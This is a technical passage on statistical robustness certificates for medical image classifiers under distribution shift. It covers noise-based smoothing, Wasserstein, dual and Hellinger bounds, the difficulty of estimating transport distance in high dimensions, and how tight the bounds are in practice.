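Suppose a hospital adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel before the network classifies an image. Noisy copies of two similar images are hard to tell apart, so the network is about equally accurate on both. Kumar and colleagues use this to bound the network's accuracy.

Suppose two images x and x′ have the same label and are a Euclidean distance d apart. Their noisy copies follow Gaussians centred on x and x′. The noisy model is right when the noisy copy falls in the set of images to which the network assigns that label, so its accuracy on x and x′ can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two Gaussians.

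This distance is easy to compute because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the line through x and x′ matters. The Gaussian around x has the higher density on its own side of the midpoint, which is d/2 from either centre. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The Gaussian around x gives its own side probability Φ(d/2σ), the other Gaussian gives that side Φ(−d/2σ), and the difference is

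ψ(d) = Φ(d/2σ) − Φ(−d/2σ) = erf(d/(2√2·σ)),

where erf, the error function, is a rescaled version of Φ.

The rest follows the coupling proof. The drop in accuracy from P to Q is at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs of a coupling. The slope of ψ is a bell curve, which falls as d grows, so ψ is concave, and the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average. With a transport radius ρ,

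accuracy on Q ≥ accuracy on P − erf(ρ/(2√2·σ)).

For σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, accuracy falls by at most 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 0.197. The proof needs the label-preserving cost but assumes nothing about the network.

A simple classifier reaches this limit. Suppose its decision boundary is flat and every source image lies 0.125 from it, on the correct side. Under the noise, it classifies each image correctly with probability Φ(0.25), or about 0.60. Shifting every image 0.25 straight across the boundary reduces this to about 0.40.

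The noisy model does have a small Lipschitz constant, but the noise determines it. The slope of ψ is largest at 0, where it is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.5, the sensitivity certificate for the error rate is 0.8, even though the error penalty jumps from 0 to 1.

Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it by 0.55 in L2 distance, which made the bound for the best 1-Lipschitz network vacuous. With noise of σ = 0.5, the noisy model loses at most 42 percentage points of accuracy. The same brightening moves a 224 by 224 greyscale image by 2.24, and the limit rises to 97 points. Reducing it to 20 would take σ = 4.4, more than four times the range of pixel values, and that much noise would obscure the image.

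The guarantee covers only the noisy model, so developers have to measure accuracy on P with the noise switched on. The noisy model may also give different answers for the same patient on different runs. A majority vote over many noisy copies is more stable, and its error rate is at most twice that of the noisy model, because the vote can be wrong on an image only if at least half of the individual answers are wrong.

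### Confident predictions and individual certificates

The erf bound assumes the least favourable accuracy on each image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a sharper bound for any architecture. If the noisy model is right with probability p on an image, this probability stays at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) after the image moves a distance d. For p = 0.99, d = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, it stays above 0.966, so it drops by at most 0.024, compared with 0.197 under the erf bound.

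An adversary limited only by average distance can do more damage by moving a few images far than by moving all of them slightly. If p = 0.99 for every source image, the worst plan moves about 15 per cent of them by 1.65 each, and accuracy falls by at most 0.125. This is well below the erf bound of 0.197, but developers have to run many noisy copies of each image to estimate p, while the erf bound needs only one copy per image.

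Most work on input noise certifies individual predictions of the majority vote. *Position* (2025) gives the standard certified radius as

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower confidence limit on the probability of the most likely class and p_B an upper limit on that of the runner-up. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain the formula by a Lipschitz constant: as the input changes, Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

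Recent work improves these individual certificates. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) increases certified accuracy by combining the noise with information about the model's Lipschitz continuity and using less conservative confidence intervals. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level differ between regions of the input space, as long as the certified ball stays inside one region. That condition would be a problem for a bound on average shift, because a limit on W1 allows some images to cross into a region with different noise.

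### Noise in colour, hue and brightness

Colour changes can be large in pixel distance without making an image any harder to recognise, so Kumar and colleagues measure them by a few parameters instead. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 to the power of θ_R, θ_G and θ_B respectively, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. Two shifts in a row are equivalent to one shift with the parameters added. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest parameter vector whose shift turns one into the other, or infinity if there is none.

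The noise is now a random colour shift with Gaussian parameters. If x′ is a colour-shifted copy of x, the noisy copies of x′ are the noisy copies of x with a constant added to the random parameters. The overlap argument therefore gives the same erf bound, but in three dimensions regardless of the number of pixels.

Brightness and saturation shifts have two parameters, and the noise in each is uniform between 0 and a. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the parameters. The noise therefore covers a square of side a, and a shift of ρ moves that square off at most ρ/a of its original area, so accuracy falls by at most ρ/a. With a = 12, a level that Kumar and colleagues used, doubling the mean brightness before rescaling lowers accuracy by at most 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points.

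Noise can completely remove the effect of a hue shift. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and if the noise rotates it by a random angle from the full circle, an image and its hue-shifted version have the same distribution of noisy copies, so the bound on the drop in accuracy is 0 for every hue shift. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with such rotations had a certified accuracy of 87.9 per cent. Kumar and colleagues also made a model immune to colour shifts by keeping one randomly chosen colour channel and rescaling it, for a certified accuracy of 87.1 per cent.

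For shifts that do reduce the bound, they compared the certified accuracy of the noisy model with the accuracy of an ordinary network on randomly shifted images. The certified accuracy was often higher, so the certificates are useful as well as valid. Their confidence limits are probably slightly too optimistic. They used 100,000 samples for each certificate, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so some samples must share an image. If the samples came from the 10,000 test images, the choice of those images would add an error of about one percentage point at the stated 99.9 per cent confidence.

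These distances also exclude many shifts. If a new scanner changes the colours and slightly blurs the image, no colour shift turns the old image into the new one, so the distance is infinite and there is no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues note that their fixed distances may not capture changes such as weather and facial expressions.

They also tested pixel noise against an attacker who alters only the images that need the smallest changes to be misclassified. The average size of the alterations is an upper bound on W1, so the erf bound applies. The certified accuracy was far above the accuracy of an undefended network under attack. Another experiment used training data poisoned with small changes meant to make the trained model fail on clean images. The bound works in both directions, so accuracy on held-out poisoned images gives a lower bound on accuracy on clean ones.

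### Pricing the worst change to each image

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, leave the input as it is and apply the pricing formula for the worst risk, with squared distance as the cost. The loss on each source point becomes a priced worst case,

φ_γ(x, y) = max over x′ of { g(x′, y) − γ·‖x′ − x‖² }.

Here γ is the price of each unit of squared distance. By this definition, g(x′, y) ≤ φ_γ(x, y) + γ·‖x′ − x‖² for every pair with the same label. Averaging over a coupling gives the dual certificate,

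R_Q ≤ E_P[φ_γ] + γ·ρ₂²,

where ρ₂ is a limit on the Wasserstein-2 distance. (Sinha and colleagues state their radius as an average squared distance, which is ρ₂² here.) As before, any price gives a valid bound.

For example, suppose the input is a single number x, the loss is 1/(1 + e^x), and all the source data is at x = 3, where the loss is 0.047. The steepest slope of this loss is 1/4, at x = 0, so for ρ₂ = 0.5 the Lipschitz bound is 0.047 + 0.125 = 0.172. With a penalty coefficient of γ = 0.07, the adversary does best by moving the data to x = 2.5, where the loss is 0.076. The penalty for that move is 0.07 × 0.25 = 0.0175, so φ is 0.058. Adding γ·ρ₂² = 0.0175 gives a certificate of 0.076, which is exact because moving all the data to 2.5 produces that risk.

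A gradient search for the maximum can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. If it does, the computed φ is too small and the certificate is false. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by setting the penalty for perturbing the data high enough that only one peak is possible.

Let H be the largest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes with the input. Along any straight line, the slope of the loss increases at a rate of at most H, and the slope of the penalty term increases at exactly 2γ. If 2γ is greater than H, the loss minus the penalty is strictly concave, and gradient ascent finds its only peak. In the example, H is about 0.096, so any γ above 0.048 meets this condition, including 0.07. Sinha and colleagues require γ to be at least H, but for squared distance it only needs to exceed H/2.

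The certificate therefore depends on the gradient's Lipschitz constant, H, instead of the network's. ReLU networks generally have no finite H, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for these networks. They recommend smooth activation functions such as the ELU, which maps an input s to s when s is positive and to e^s − 1 when s is negative.

Even for smooth networks, a proven H can be very large. One of their propositions bounds H using the norms of the weight matrices. For ten ELU layers, each with norm 2, the product of the norms is 2^10 = 1,024, while the bound on how fast the gradient changes is about 2.1 million, roughly twice the square of that product. The loss function changes this figure further. A safe γ is then above one million, so the term γ·ρ₂² alone reaches 1 at a radius of about 0.001. For a loss between 0 and 1, the norm-product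 bound becomes vacuous at the same radius.

At smaller radii, a proven H is more useful, because it turns the small-radius formula for order 2 into a certificate. A move of length t raises the loss by at most the slope at the starting point times t, plus ½Ht², so

R_Q ≤ R_P + ρ₂·(root-mean-square slope at the source data) + ½H·ρ₂².

This requires no search and gives 0.082 in the example, compared with 0.076 for the dual certificate. H is multiplied by the square of the radius, so H's contribution falls by a factor of 100 when the radius falls by a factor of 10.

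In their experiment on MNIST digits, Sinha and colleagues checked concavity on the training images instead of relying on a proven H. They trained a convolutional network with ELU activations. Before each weight update, they shifted the training images to increase the loss as much as possible, minus a penalty for the size of the shift. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The network classified at least 99 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. With a penalty of about 0.37, the search for the worst-case shift was strictly concave for 98 per cent of the training images. With half that penalty, which allows larger shifts, it was non-concave for more than 10 per cent.

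The remaining 2 per cent of images prevent a strict guarantee, because the search may have underestimated their φ. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing the curvature at each training image as a check, but this is also approximate, since the search moves away from that image. They call their method a heuristic for large shifts, but it is safer to call the MNIST certificate an estimate at small radii as well.

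Sampling error is less of a problem. Their general theorem holds for all predictors in a class at once, and they concede that its error term may be too large for practical use. But if the developers fixed one predictor before collecting the test set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error just as it does for R_P, because φ lies between 0 and the maximum loss.

### Measuring overlap instead of distance

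Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need only the mean, variance and maximum of the loss, so their certificate works for a network that developers can query but not inspect. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance,

η = √( ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² ),

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they do not overlap at all. It does not depend on a ground metric.

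Let V be the variance of the loss under P, M its maximum, and s = η²(2 − η²). Then, for small enough η,

R_Q ≤ R_P + 2(1 − η²)·√(s·V) + s·(M − R_P − V/(M − R_P)).

The square-root term covers changes in how common the existing cases are. If the loss varies a lot, Q can raise the risk by giving more weight to the difficult cases. The last term covers new cases that Q may contain. At η = 0.1, s is 0.0199, so about 2 per cent of the data may be anything, including inputs with the maximum loss.

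For the error rate e, the variance is e(1 − e) and the maximum is 1, so the formula becomes

e_Q ≤ e + 2(1 − η²)·√(s·e(1 − e)) + s·(1 − 2e),

which holds as long as η² ≤ 1 − √e. With e = 0.1 and η = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.084 + 0.016, or about 0.20.

The formula can be explained geometrically by treating √p and √q as unit vectors separated by an angle ω, where cos ω = 1 − η². The error rate under P is the squared length of the part of √p that lies on misclassified points. This rate equals sin²α, where α is the angle between √p and the space of functions that are zero on those points. Moving from √p to √q can increase this angle to at most α + ω, so the error rate under Q is at most sin²(α + ω). In the example, α is 18.4° and ω is 8.1°, so the bound is sin²(26.5°), which is again 0.20.

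The bound is exact for some changes in prevalence. If the share of tumour images rises from 10 to 20 per cent and the images within each class stay the same, the Hellinger distance is 0.1. The error rate of a classifier that labels every image healthy rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The distance for this shift is infinite under the label-preserving transport cost.

Weber and colleagues can also certify AUC, which is measured over pairs of patients rather than individual patients. They treat each pair, one positive and one negative, as a single data point whose loss is 1 if the network ranks the pair wrongly. If the images of each class shift by at most 0.1, the pairs shift by at most 0.141, and an AUC of 0.95 cannot fall below about 0.83.

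### Results on ImageNet and text

Because the certificate is computed only from a list of losses, it takes no more work for a large network than for a small one. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, to the language model BERT on Yelp reviews, and to DeBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that a model must label as agreeing, contradicting or neither. They report non-vacuous bounds in all three cases and describe the ImageNet bound as the first of its kind. EfficientNet-B7 misclassifies about 16 per cent of ImageNet images, and for that error rate the formula gives an upper bound of 28 per cent at a distance of 0.1, before any allowance for sampling error.

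In tests on 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in CIFAR-10 and Yelp, the bounds held but were clearly above the measured errors. The gap is partly because random changes rarely include the worst one, and partly because the bound also covers shifts other than changes in the class mix.

The bound was much closer on a version of MNIST. The training set showed the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the classifier learned to rely on the colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours reversed. If 10 per cent of the data are reversed, the Hellinger distance from the original data is 0.23. For a classifier with no errors on the original data, the bound on the error rate is then exactly 10 per cent, which equals the true rate if the classifier gets every reversed digit wrong.

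The finite-sample version of their bound contains an error as printed. At distance 0, it puts the true risk at or below the average loss on the sample, but the true risk exceeds that average about half the time. The bound omits the sampling error of the mean, which at their 99 per cent confidence level adds 0.016 to the error bound for the 10,000 SNLI examples and 0.036 for the 2,000 Yelp reviews. This correction does not undermine the claim that the bounds are non-vacuous at small distances.

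### When the distributions do not overlap

Like total variation, the Hellinger distance reaches its maximum whenever two distributions share no inputs, even if their inputs differ only slightly. In the first brightness example, it is 1 although the transport distance is only 0.1, so this certificate provides no guarantee for the new scanner.

The distance is also hard to estimate. Under covariate shift it depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled images would be enough in principle. But any finite sample is at distance 1 from a continuous distribution, so comparing two samples directly gives no useful answer. Weber and colleagues call estimating this distance from realistic data largely an open problem. Users of their certificate therefore usually have to assume a value for η.

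Adding noise to the input can help here because it makes distributions overlap. Two Gaussians with standard deviation σ whose centres are d apart have a squared Hellinger distance of 1 − exp(−d²/(8σ²)), which is concave in d². The squared Hellinger distance between two mixtures is at most its average over paired components. After the noise is added, the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q is therefore at most 1 − exp(−ρ₂²/(8σ²)). This bound gives η, so η doesn't have to be estimated from data.

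With σ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.25, η is at most 0.175. If the noisy model has an error rate of 1 per cent on the old images, the Hellinger formula limits its error rate on the new ones to 11.7 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent from the erf bound. If its error rate on the old images is 10 per cent, the two limits are almost the same, at 29.2 and 29.7 per cent.

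## Can the transport distance be measured?

The shift-risk bound and the certificates based on input noise or a penalized worst case all need a transport radius ρ. Developers can choose the radius in advance as a design requirement, or estimate it from samples of the old and new data.

Developers who choose a radius ρ can bound the risk for any shift up to ρ before the new scanner exists. They can also calculate the radius from the highest risk they would accept. In the brightness example, with R_P = 0.05 and L = 2, a risk limit of 0.15 gives a radius of (0.15 − 0.05)/2 = 0.05. Developers can sometimes use engineering knowledge to show that a scanner stays within a radius. If the manufacturer guarantees that no pixel changes by more than 0.01, a 224 by 224 image moves by at most 2.24, so 2.24 is a valid radius.

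An estimated radius supports a claim about one new distribution, with a stated confidence, until the data change again. Paired scans give the easiest estimate, because the sampling error of their average distance shrinks like 1/√n for n pairs in any dimension. Most hospitals have only two unpaired collections of images, and for those the estimate is much harder. (If the images have no labels, the estimate also covers only the inputs, so the bound needs a further assumption about the labels.)

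### Why two samples look too far apart

The obvious estimate of W1(P, Q) is the transport distance between the two samples, W1(P̂, Q̂). If each sample has n points, this is the smallest average distance possible when each old point is paired with a different new point.

The distance between two samples overestimates W1(P, Q) on average. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W1(P, Q) is the difference between the averages of some 1-Lipschitz function φ under the two distributions. The sample averages of φ differ by the same amount on average, but the distance between the samples is the largest difference that any 1-Lipschitz function gives, so it is at least as large. Suppose two identical scanners each produce images of brightness 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. Two images, one from each, differ by 0.4 half of the time, so the average sample distance is 0.2 although the true distance is 0.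 With 100 images from each, the average sample distance is still about 0.02.

An overestimate is at least safe. Let D be the largest possible distance between two points. Replacing one image changes the sample distance by at most D/n, so the sample distance rarely strays far from its average, a fact that Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, also prove for the distance between a sample and its source. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, then gives, with 95 per cent confidence,

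W1(P, Q) ≤ W1(P̂, Q̂) + D·√(ln 20 / n).

For 10,000 brightness values from each scanner, the extra term is 0.017. The right-hand side is a valid radius in any dimension, but in high dimensions it can be far too large.

### The curse of dimensionality

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that in dimension d ≥ 3 the average W1 distance between a distribution and a sample of n points shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d) if the distribution's tails are light enough. For points drawn uniformly from a cube, it shrinks no faster. Weed and Bach credit Dudley with the same lower bound for every distribution that has a density.

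For a million points in 100 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 10^(−0.06), or about 0.87. Reducing this factor to 0.5 would take 2^100 points, or about 10^30.

Fournier and Guillin explain the slow rate by cutting the cube into about n small cubes. Many of these contain no sample point, so the mass in them has to travel. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, balls of radius 2 around a million sample points together fill at most 0.03 per cent of the cube. Nearly all the mass is therefore more than 2 away from every sample point, and W1 between the distribution and the sample is about 2 or more.

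Two separate samples from this distribution are, on average, at least 2 apart. Brightening every pixel of a 100-pixel image by 0.01 moves the image by only 0.1, so sampling error alone is at least 20 times as large as that shift. With L = 0.5, an estimated radius of 2 adds 1 to the risk bound. If the maximum loss is also 1, the bound is vacuous even when the new scanner is identical to the old one.

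Better sampling would not help, because the volume argument applies to any million points, however well placed. Kuhn and colleagues cite a general result that the distance from a distribution to the closest n-point distribution can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). A cleverer formula would not help much either, because Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) show in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* that without further structure in the data, the plain sample distance is close to the best possible estimate in high dimensions.

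### Data with fewer dimensions

Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space. Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data. This dimension describes how quickly the number of balls needed to cover nearly all of the data grows as the balls shrink. If the images lie on a smooth five-dimensional surface, the factor for a million points is 10^(−6/5), or about 0.06, however many pixels each image has.

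The data may lie close to such a surface rather than exactly on it. The faster rate then holds up to a certain sample size, and the slow rate applies to larger samples. If every image is within 1 per cent of the data's diameter from a five-dimensional surface, Weed and Bach's theorem gives the faster rate for samples of up to about 41 million images.

With its constants included, the theorem bounds the average distance in this example by about 60·n^(−1/5) diameters, which is 3.8 diameters for a million points and 1.8 for 41 million. Since no distance can exceed one diameter, the theorem gives no information at any sample size it covers. The bound is smaller for tightly clustered data. For ten clusters with a radius of 1 per cent of the diameter, 25,000 points bring it down to 0.24 diameters. Fournier and Guillin leave their constant unspecified, but *Convergence of the empirical measure in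 expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) later derived explicit bounds.

Developers who use the 95 per cent formula don't need to know any of these constants or the intrinsic dimension. If the intrinsic dimension is low, the computed distance between the samples is smaller.

The transport distance can also be easier to estimate when the shift changes only a few directions in the data. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that an estimator can use this structure to avoid the curse of dimensionality, but they conjecture that no estimator that runs in a reasonable time can.

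### Entropic transport

The plan in Chen and Xia's bound comes from entropic transport, which minimises the average distance plus β times the plan's relative entropy to an independent pairing. W_β denotes the minimum of this sum. The entropy penalty favours plans that spread each point's mass over many destinations, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the best plan quickly even for large samples. Exact matching takes time that grows roughly as n³, according to *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (Papp and Sherlock, 2022).

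The penalty is never negative, so W_β is never below W1 and can replace it in the shift-risk bound, though the bound becomes somewhat looser. As *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out, W_β is generally positive even between a distribution and itself. For the old scanner's brightness values with β = 0.1, it is 0.067.

The penalty is attractive because it gives a faster convergence rate. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018) studies a version that subtracts the cost of moving each distribution onto itself, and proves that its sampling error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. The constant multiplying this rate grows as β falls. In the bounds that *Statistical optimal transport* reviews, it grows like a power of 1/β whose exponent is proportional to d, so it can be extremely large for high-dimensional data. *Sparse Regularized Optimal Transport without Curse of Dimensionality*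 (2025) proves the 1/√n rate for a different family of penalties, but again for the penalised cost, not for W1.

A small penalty can't avoid the curse in practice. For two samples of n points, the best exact matching has a relative entropy of ln n, so

W1(P̂, Q̂) ≤ W_β(P̂, Q̂) ≤ W1(P̂, Q̂) + β·ln n.

With a million points and β = 0.001, the value in Chen and Xia's tests, the two costs differ by at most 0.014, so almost all of the overestimate remains in the entropic cost. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) reports consistent results from experiments with points spread evenly over a cube. The error shrank about as slowly as for plain transport when β was small, and at the fast rate only when β was above 1.

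### Subtracting the sampling error

Chen and Xia try to measure the sampling error and remove it. They split the old sample into halves S′ and S″, and the new one into T′ and T″. Their debiased estimate is

√| ½W(S′, T′)² + ½W(S″, T″)² − ½W(S′, S″)² − ½W(T′, T″)² |,

where W is the entropic cost. The distances between old and new halves contain both the shift and the sampling error, while the distances between halves of the same sample contain only the sampling error. In a test with 70-dimensional normal distributions, the plain estimate was far too high and the debiased one stayed close to the truth.

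Their guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. It applies to β = 0 and light-tailed distributions. For any tolerance ε, the probability of an error above ε falls exponentially with the sample sizes once these exceed some number N. The theorem gives no value for N, so a hospital cannot tell whether its own samples are large enough. Since no estimator can improve on the slow rate in general, N must be very large for some high-dimensional distributions.

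The estimate can also be too low, and then the shift-risk bound is false. In the extreme case of one image in each half, each W is the distance between two images, and the expression inside the absolute value averages to the squared distance between the mean old image and the mean new one. If the new scanner raises the contrast but leaves the mean image unchanged, this average is 0, however large the true transport distance is.

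Larger samples correct this only slowly. Suppose the old data follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and the new data have the same mean but a different spread. For the Wasserstein-2 distance, where the calculation is simple, the expression inside the absolute value averages at most 49 per cent of the true squared distance, even with a million points in each half. In Chen and Xia's test, the two normal distributions differed only in their means. This is the most favourable case, and Papp and Sherlock prove that a similar correction to the squared Wasserstein-2 distance then has no bias.

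Papp and Sherlock also advise against taking absolute values. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the noise is larger than the signal or an assumption has failed. Taking the absolute value hides the problem by making the result look like a plausible distance.

Their own correction takes two samples from one of the distributions and subtracts the distance between them. On average, this gives an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance if the best plan for moving the other distribution onto that one never pushes two points further apart. They expect users will usually be unable to verify this condition.

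Without the squares, the same subtraction gives a lower bound on average, whatever the shape of the distributions. This also works for W1. A lower bound cannot serve as ρ, but it can show that a radius is too small. For example, if developers promised safety up to a distance of 0.05 and the lower bound is 0.08 after allowing for noise, the promise does not cover the new data.

### Radii that shrink like 1/√n

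Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that with a radius of order 1/√n in any dimension, the worst risk over the ball around a sample of n points is at least the true risk, apart from a remainder of order 1/n. Earlier guarantees needed a radius of order n^(−1/d) in high dimensions. For a million points in 100 dimensions, Gao's radius is 0.001 and the earlier one is 0.87, before constants.

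Gao's result is consistent with the curse of dimensionality because the ball no longer has to contain the true distribution. A small W1 between a sample and its source would make the sample averages accurate for every 1-Lipschitz function at once, but a risk guarantee requires accurate averages only for the losses under study. For one fixed loss, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of order 1/√n in any dimension, and Gao extends this rate to classes of losses.

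In this theorem, the sample is drawn from P and the true risk is measured under the same P. If a hospital set ρ = 0.001 in the shift-risk bound because it had a million old images, the bound would cover the sampling error in those images but almost no change of scanner.

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, by Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, removes the remainder and allows for a real shift. It uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, with half the squared distance as the transport cost. With high probability, the worst risk within radius ρ of the sample is at least the risk on every Q whose squared distance from P is at most ρ(ρ − ρ_n), where ρ_n is of order 1/√n. If ρ_n = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, this covers shifts of up to √(0.1 × 0.08), or about 0.089. Sampling error takes up a small part of the radius, leaving the rest for the new scanner. But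 we can't tell from old images whether the new scanner lies within 0.089, so someone still has to choose or measure the size of the shift. The theorem also requires losses with smooth derivatives, which excludes most ReLU networks.

### Choosing the ground metric

Even a perfectly measured distance can be a poor guide to harm. Moving a white square of 50 by 50 pixels one pixel to the right in a black 224 by 224 image turns one column of 50 pixels black and another white, which changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √100 = 10. Erasing the lesion in the earlier example changes an image by 2, although it reverses the correct diagnosis. The loss of a classifier that responds properly to the lesion had a slope of at least 0.4, so for the harmless translation the bound on the increase in loss is at least 4, even though the loss cannot exceed 1.

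We could define the distance between two images as the smallest Euclidean distance after sliding one of them by a few pixels. The distance between an image and its translated copy would then be 0, so if the predictor's loss differed at all between them, the Lipschitz constant would be infinite. A metric that is invariant to a transformation is therefore useful only with a predictor that is also invariant to it. Kumar and colleagues achieved this for hue by adding random hue rotations to the input.

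A milder remedy is to give less weight to directions that affect the loss less. Suppose each image has two measurements, u and v, and the loss is 0.01·u + v. A new scanner raises u by 10 and v by 0.1, so the risk rises by 0.2. In the Euclidean metric, the Lipschitz constant is about 1 and the transport distance is about 10, so the bound on the rise is about 10. If we instead measure distance as 0.01·|u − u′| + |v − v′|, the constant is exactly 1 and the transport distance is 0.2, so the bound equals the actual rise of 0.2.

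In the extreme case, the distance between two labelled points is the difference between their losses. The Lipschitz constant is then 1 for any network. But computing the distance requires labelled images from the new scanner, and a hospital that has those images can measure the risk directly.

### Measuring in feature space

A trained network contains a metric of its own. We can split the predictor into an encoder e, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into the output. Let L_encoder be the Lipschitz constant of the encoder and L_head that of the loss as a function of the features. Chen and Xia note that their theory treats learned features in the same way as raw inputs, and the coupling proof does too. If paired points share a label,

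R_Q ≤ R_P + L_head·W1(features).

This bound is never worse than the one that multiplies the two constants. Take the best coupling of the inputs and encode both images in every pair. The result is a coupling of the features, and the features in each pair are at most L_encoder·d(x, x′) apart. Since W1 is the smallest average over all couplings, W1(features) ≤ L_encoder·W1(inputs). Multiplying by L_head gives

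L_head·W1(features) ≤ L_head·L_encoder·W1(inputs).

The gain can be large because L_encoder measures the stretch in the direction that the encoder stretches most, while the shift may be in a different direction. Suppose an encoder multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and a new scanner adds 1 to the second coordinate of every image. The inputs move by 1, but the features move by only 0.1. The input bound is then L_head × 10, while the feature bound is L_head × 0.1, which is a hundred times smaller. An encoder that subtracts each image's mean brightness would remove a uniform brightening.

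The head is often a single matrix followed by the loss. Its certificate is then the norm of that matrix times the Lipschitz constant of the loss (√2 for cross-entropy). The bound no longer includes the huge product of the earlier layers' norms, because it uses the features measured on the two samples of real images instead of the encoder's worst case.

Sampling error remains a problem. With 512 features, n^(−1/d) for a million points is 0.97, so the estimate improves only if the features vary in far fewer directions. Developers should also use old images that played no part in training the encoder. Otherwise, the two sets of features may differ merely because one set comes from training images.

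The assumption about labels also becomes harder to defend. In the earlier two-point example, the constant predictor's error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 under covariate shift. If the encoder gives every input the same features, the distance between the unlabelled features is 0 because the encoder has erased the information that would reveal the shift. The inequality for shared labels is still correct, but unlabelled features cannot show whether its condition holds.

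The main drawback is that the radius now depends on the model. As with token vectors, rescaling the features changes every distance but no prediction, so radii from different encoders are not comparable. Retraining the encoder changes the radius even if the scanner stays the same. A regulator also cannot specify a feature-space radius for models that don't exist yet, and a manufacturer cannot promise that a scanner will stay within it. Either would have to multiply a limit on pixel changes by L_encoder to get a limit on feature changes, which brings back the large constant. If several developers share one frozen encoder, they can measure the distance once and use it for all their heads, but only after the new scanner has produced images.

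## How tight are the bounds on real models and data?

A shift-risk bound is tight if L·ρ is not much larger than the actual rise in risk. The excess has five sources, and we can quantify each with a hypothetical example.

### Where the slack enters

Suppose each image has two measurements, u and v, and the composed loss lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on u. A new scanner raises u by 0.03 and v by 0.04 in every image, so each image moves a Euclidean distance of 0.05. Since all images move by the same vector, no transport plan has a shorter average distance, and W1 is 0.05. The loss rises by 0.01 for 60 per cent of the images and falls by 0.01 for the rest. The loss has a maximum slope of 0.5, but the developers can only certify an upper bound of 10, and they estimate the transport radius as 0.1.

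Write L_true for the true Lipschitz constant and L for the certificate. For the coupling that pairs each old image with its shifted copy,

R_Q − R_P = E_π[g(x′, y) − g(x, y)]
≤ E_π[max(0, g(x′, y) − g(x, y))]
≤ L_true·E_π[|u′ − u|]
≤ L_true·W1
≤ L·W1
≤ L·ρ.

| What the bound counts | Invented value | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The true rise in risk | 0.002 | |
| Only the images whose loss rises | 0.006 | × 3 |
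| The steepest slope for every image | 0.015 | × 2.5 |
| All movement, including movement in v | 0.025 | × 1.7 |
| The certificate instead of the true constant | 0.5 | × 20 |
| The estimated radius instead of the true distance | 1.0 | × 2 |

The final bound is 500 times the true rise, and it is vacuous.

The first three increases depend on the shift. Another scanner at the same distance might move every image in the steepest direction, and the risk could then rise by 0.025 for losses that reach the bound. A bound that covers both scanners cannot be lower than 0.025 unless the developers change the ground metric, for example by giving v less weight. The last two increases come from what the developers don't know. A better algorithm or a better estimate of the distance could remove them, but the bound would still be 12.5 times the true rise.

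For a large network, the certificate can affect the tightness of the bound far more than everything else. The upper and lower limits on the Lipschitz constant of ResNet50 differed by a factor of about 10^40.

### Three certificates on a small problem

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate, which depends on how much two distributions overlap, with two certificates based on transport distance. One multiplies that distance by a Lipschitz constant. The other, the dual certificate of Sinha and colleagues, penalises moving each data point. The comparison used data simple enough that all the distances have exact formulas. Each point has two coordinates, and the two equally common classes follow Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The shift adds the same vector δ to every point, so the transport distance is the length of δ and the squared Hellinger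 distance is 1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/8).

The predictors were small, fully connected networks with smooth ELU activations. One series of networks had two hidden layers of increasing width, and the other had an increasing number of layers with four neurons each. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as the probability of the true class rises from 0 to 1.

All three bounds approached the true risk as the shift shrank to zero. The dual certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both transport certificates became looser for larger networks. The Hellinger certificate hardly depended on the architecture, because it uses only the mean, variance and maximum of the loss.

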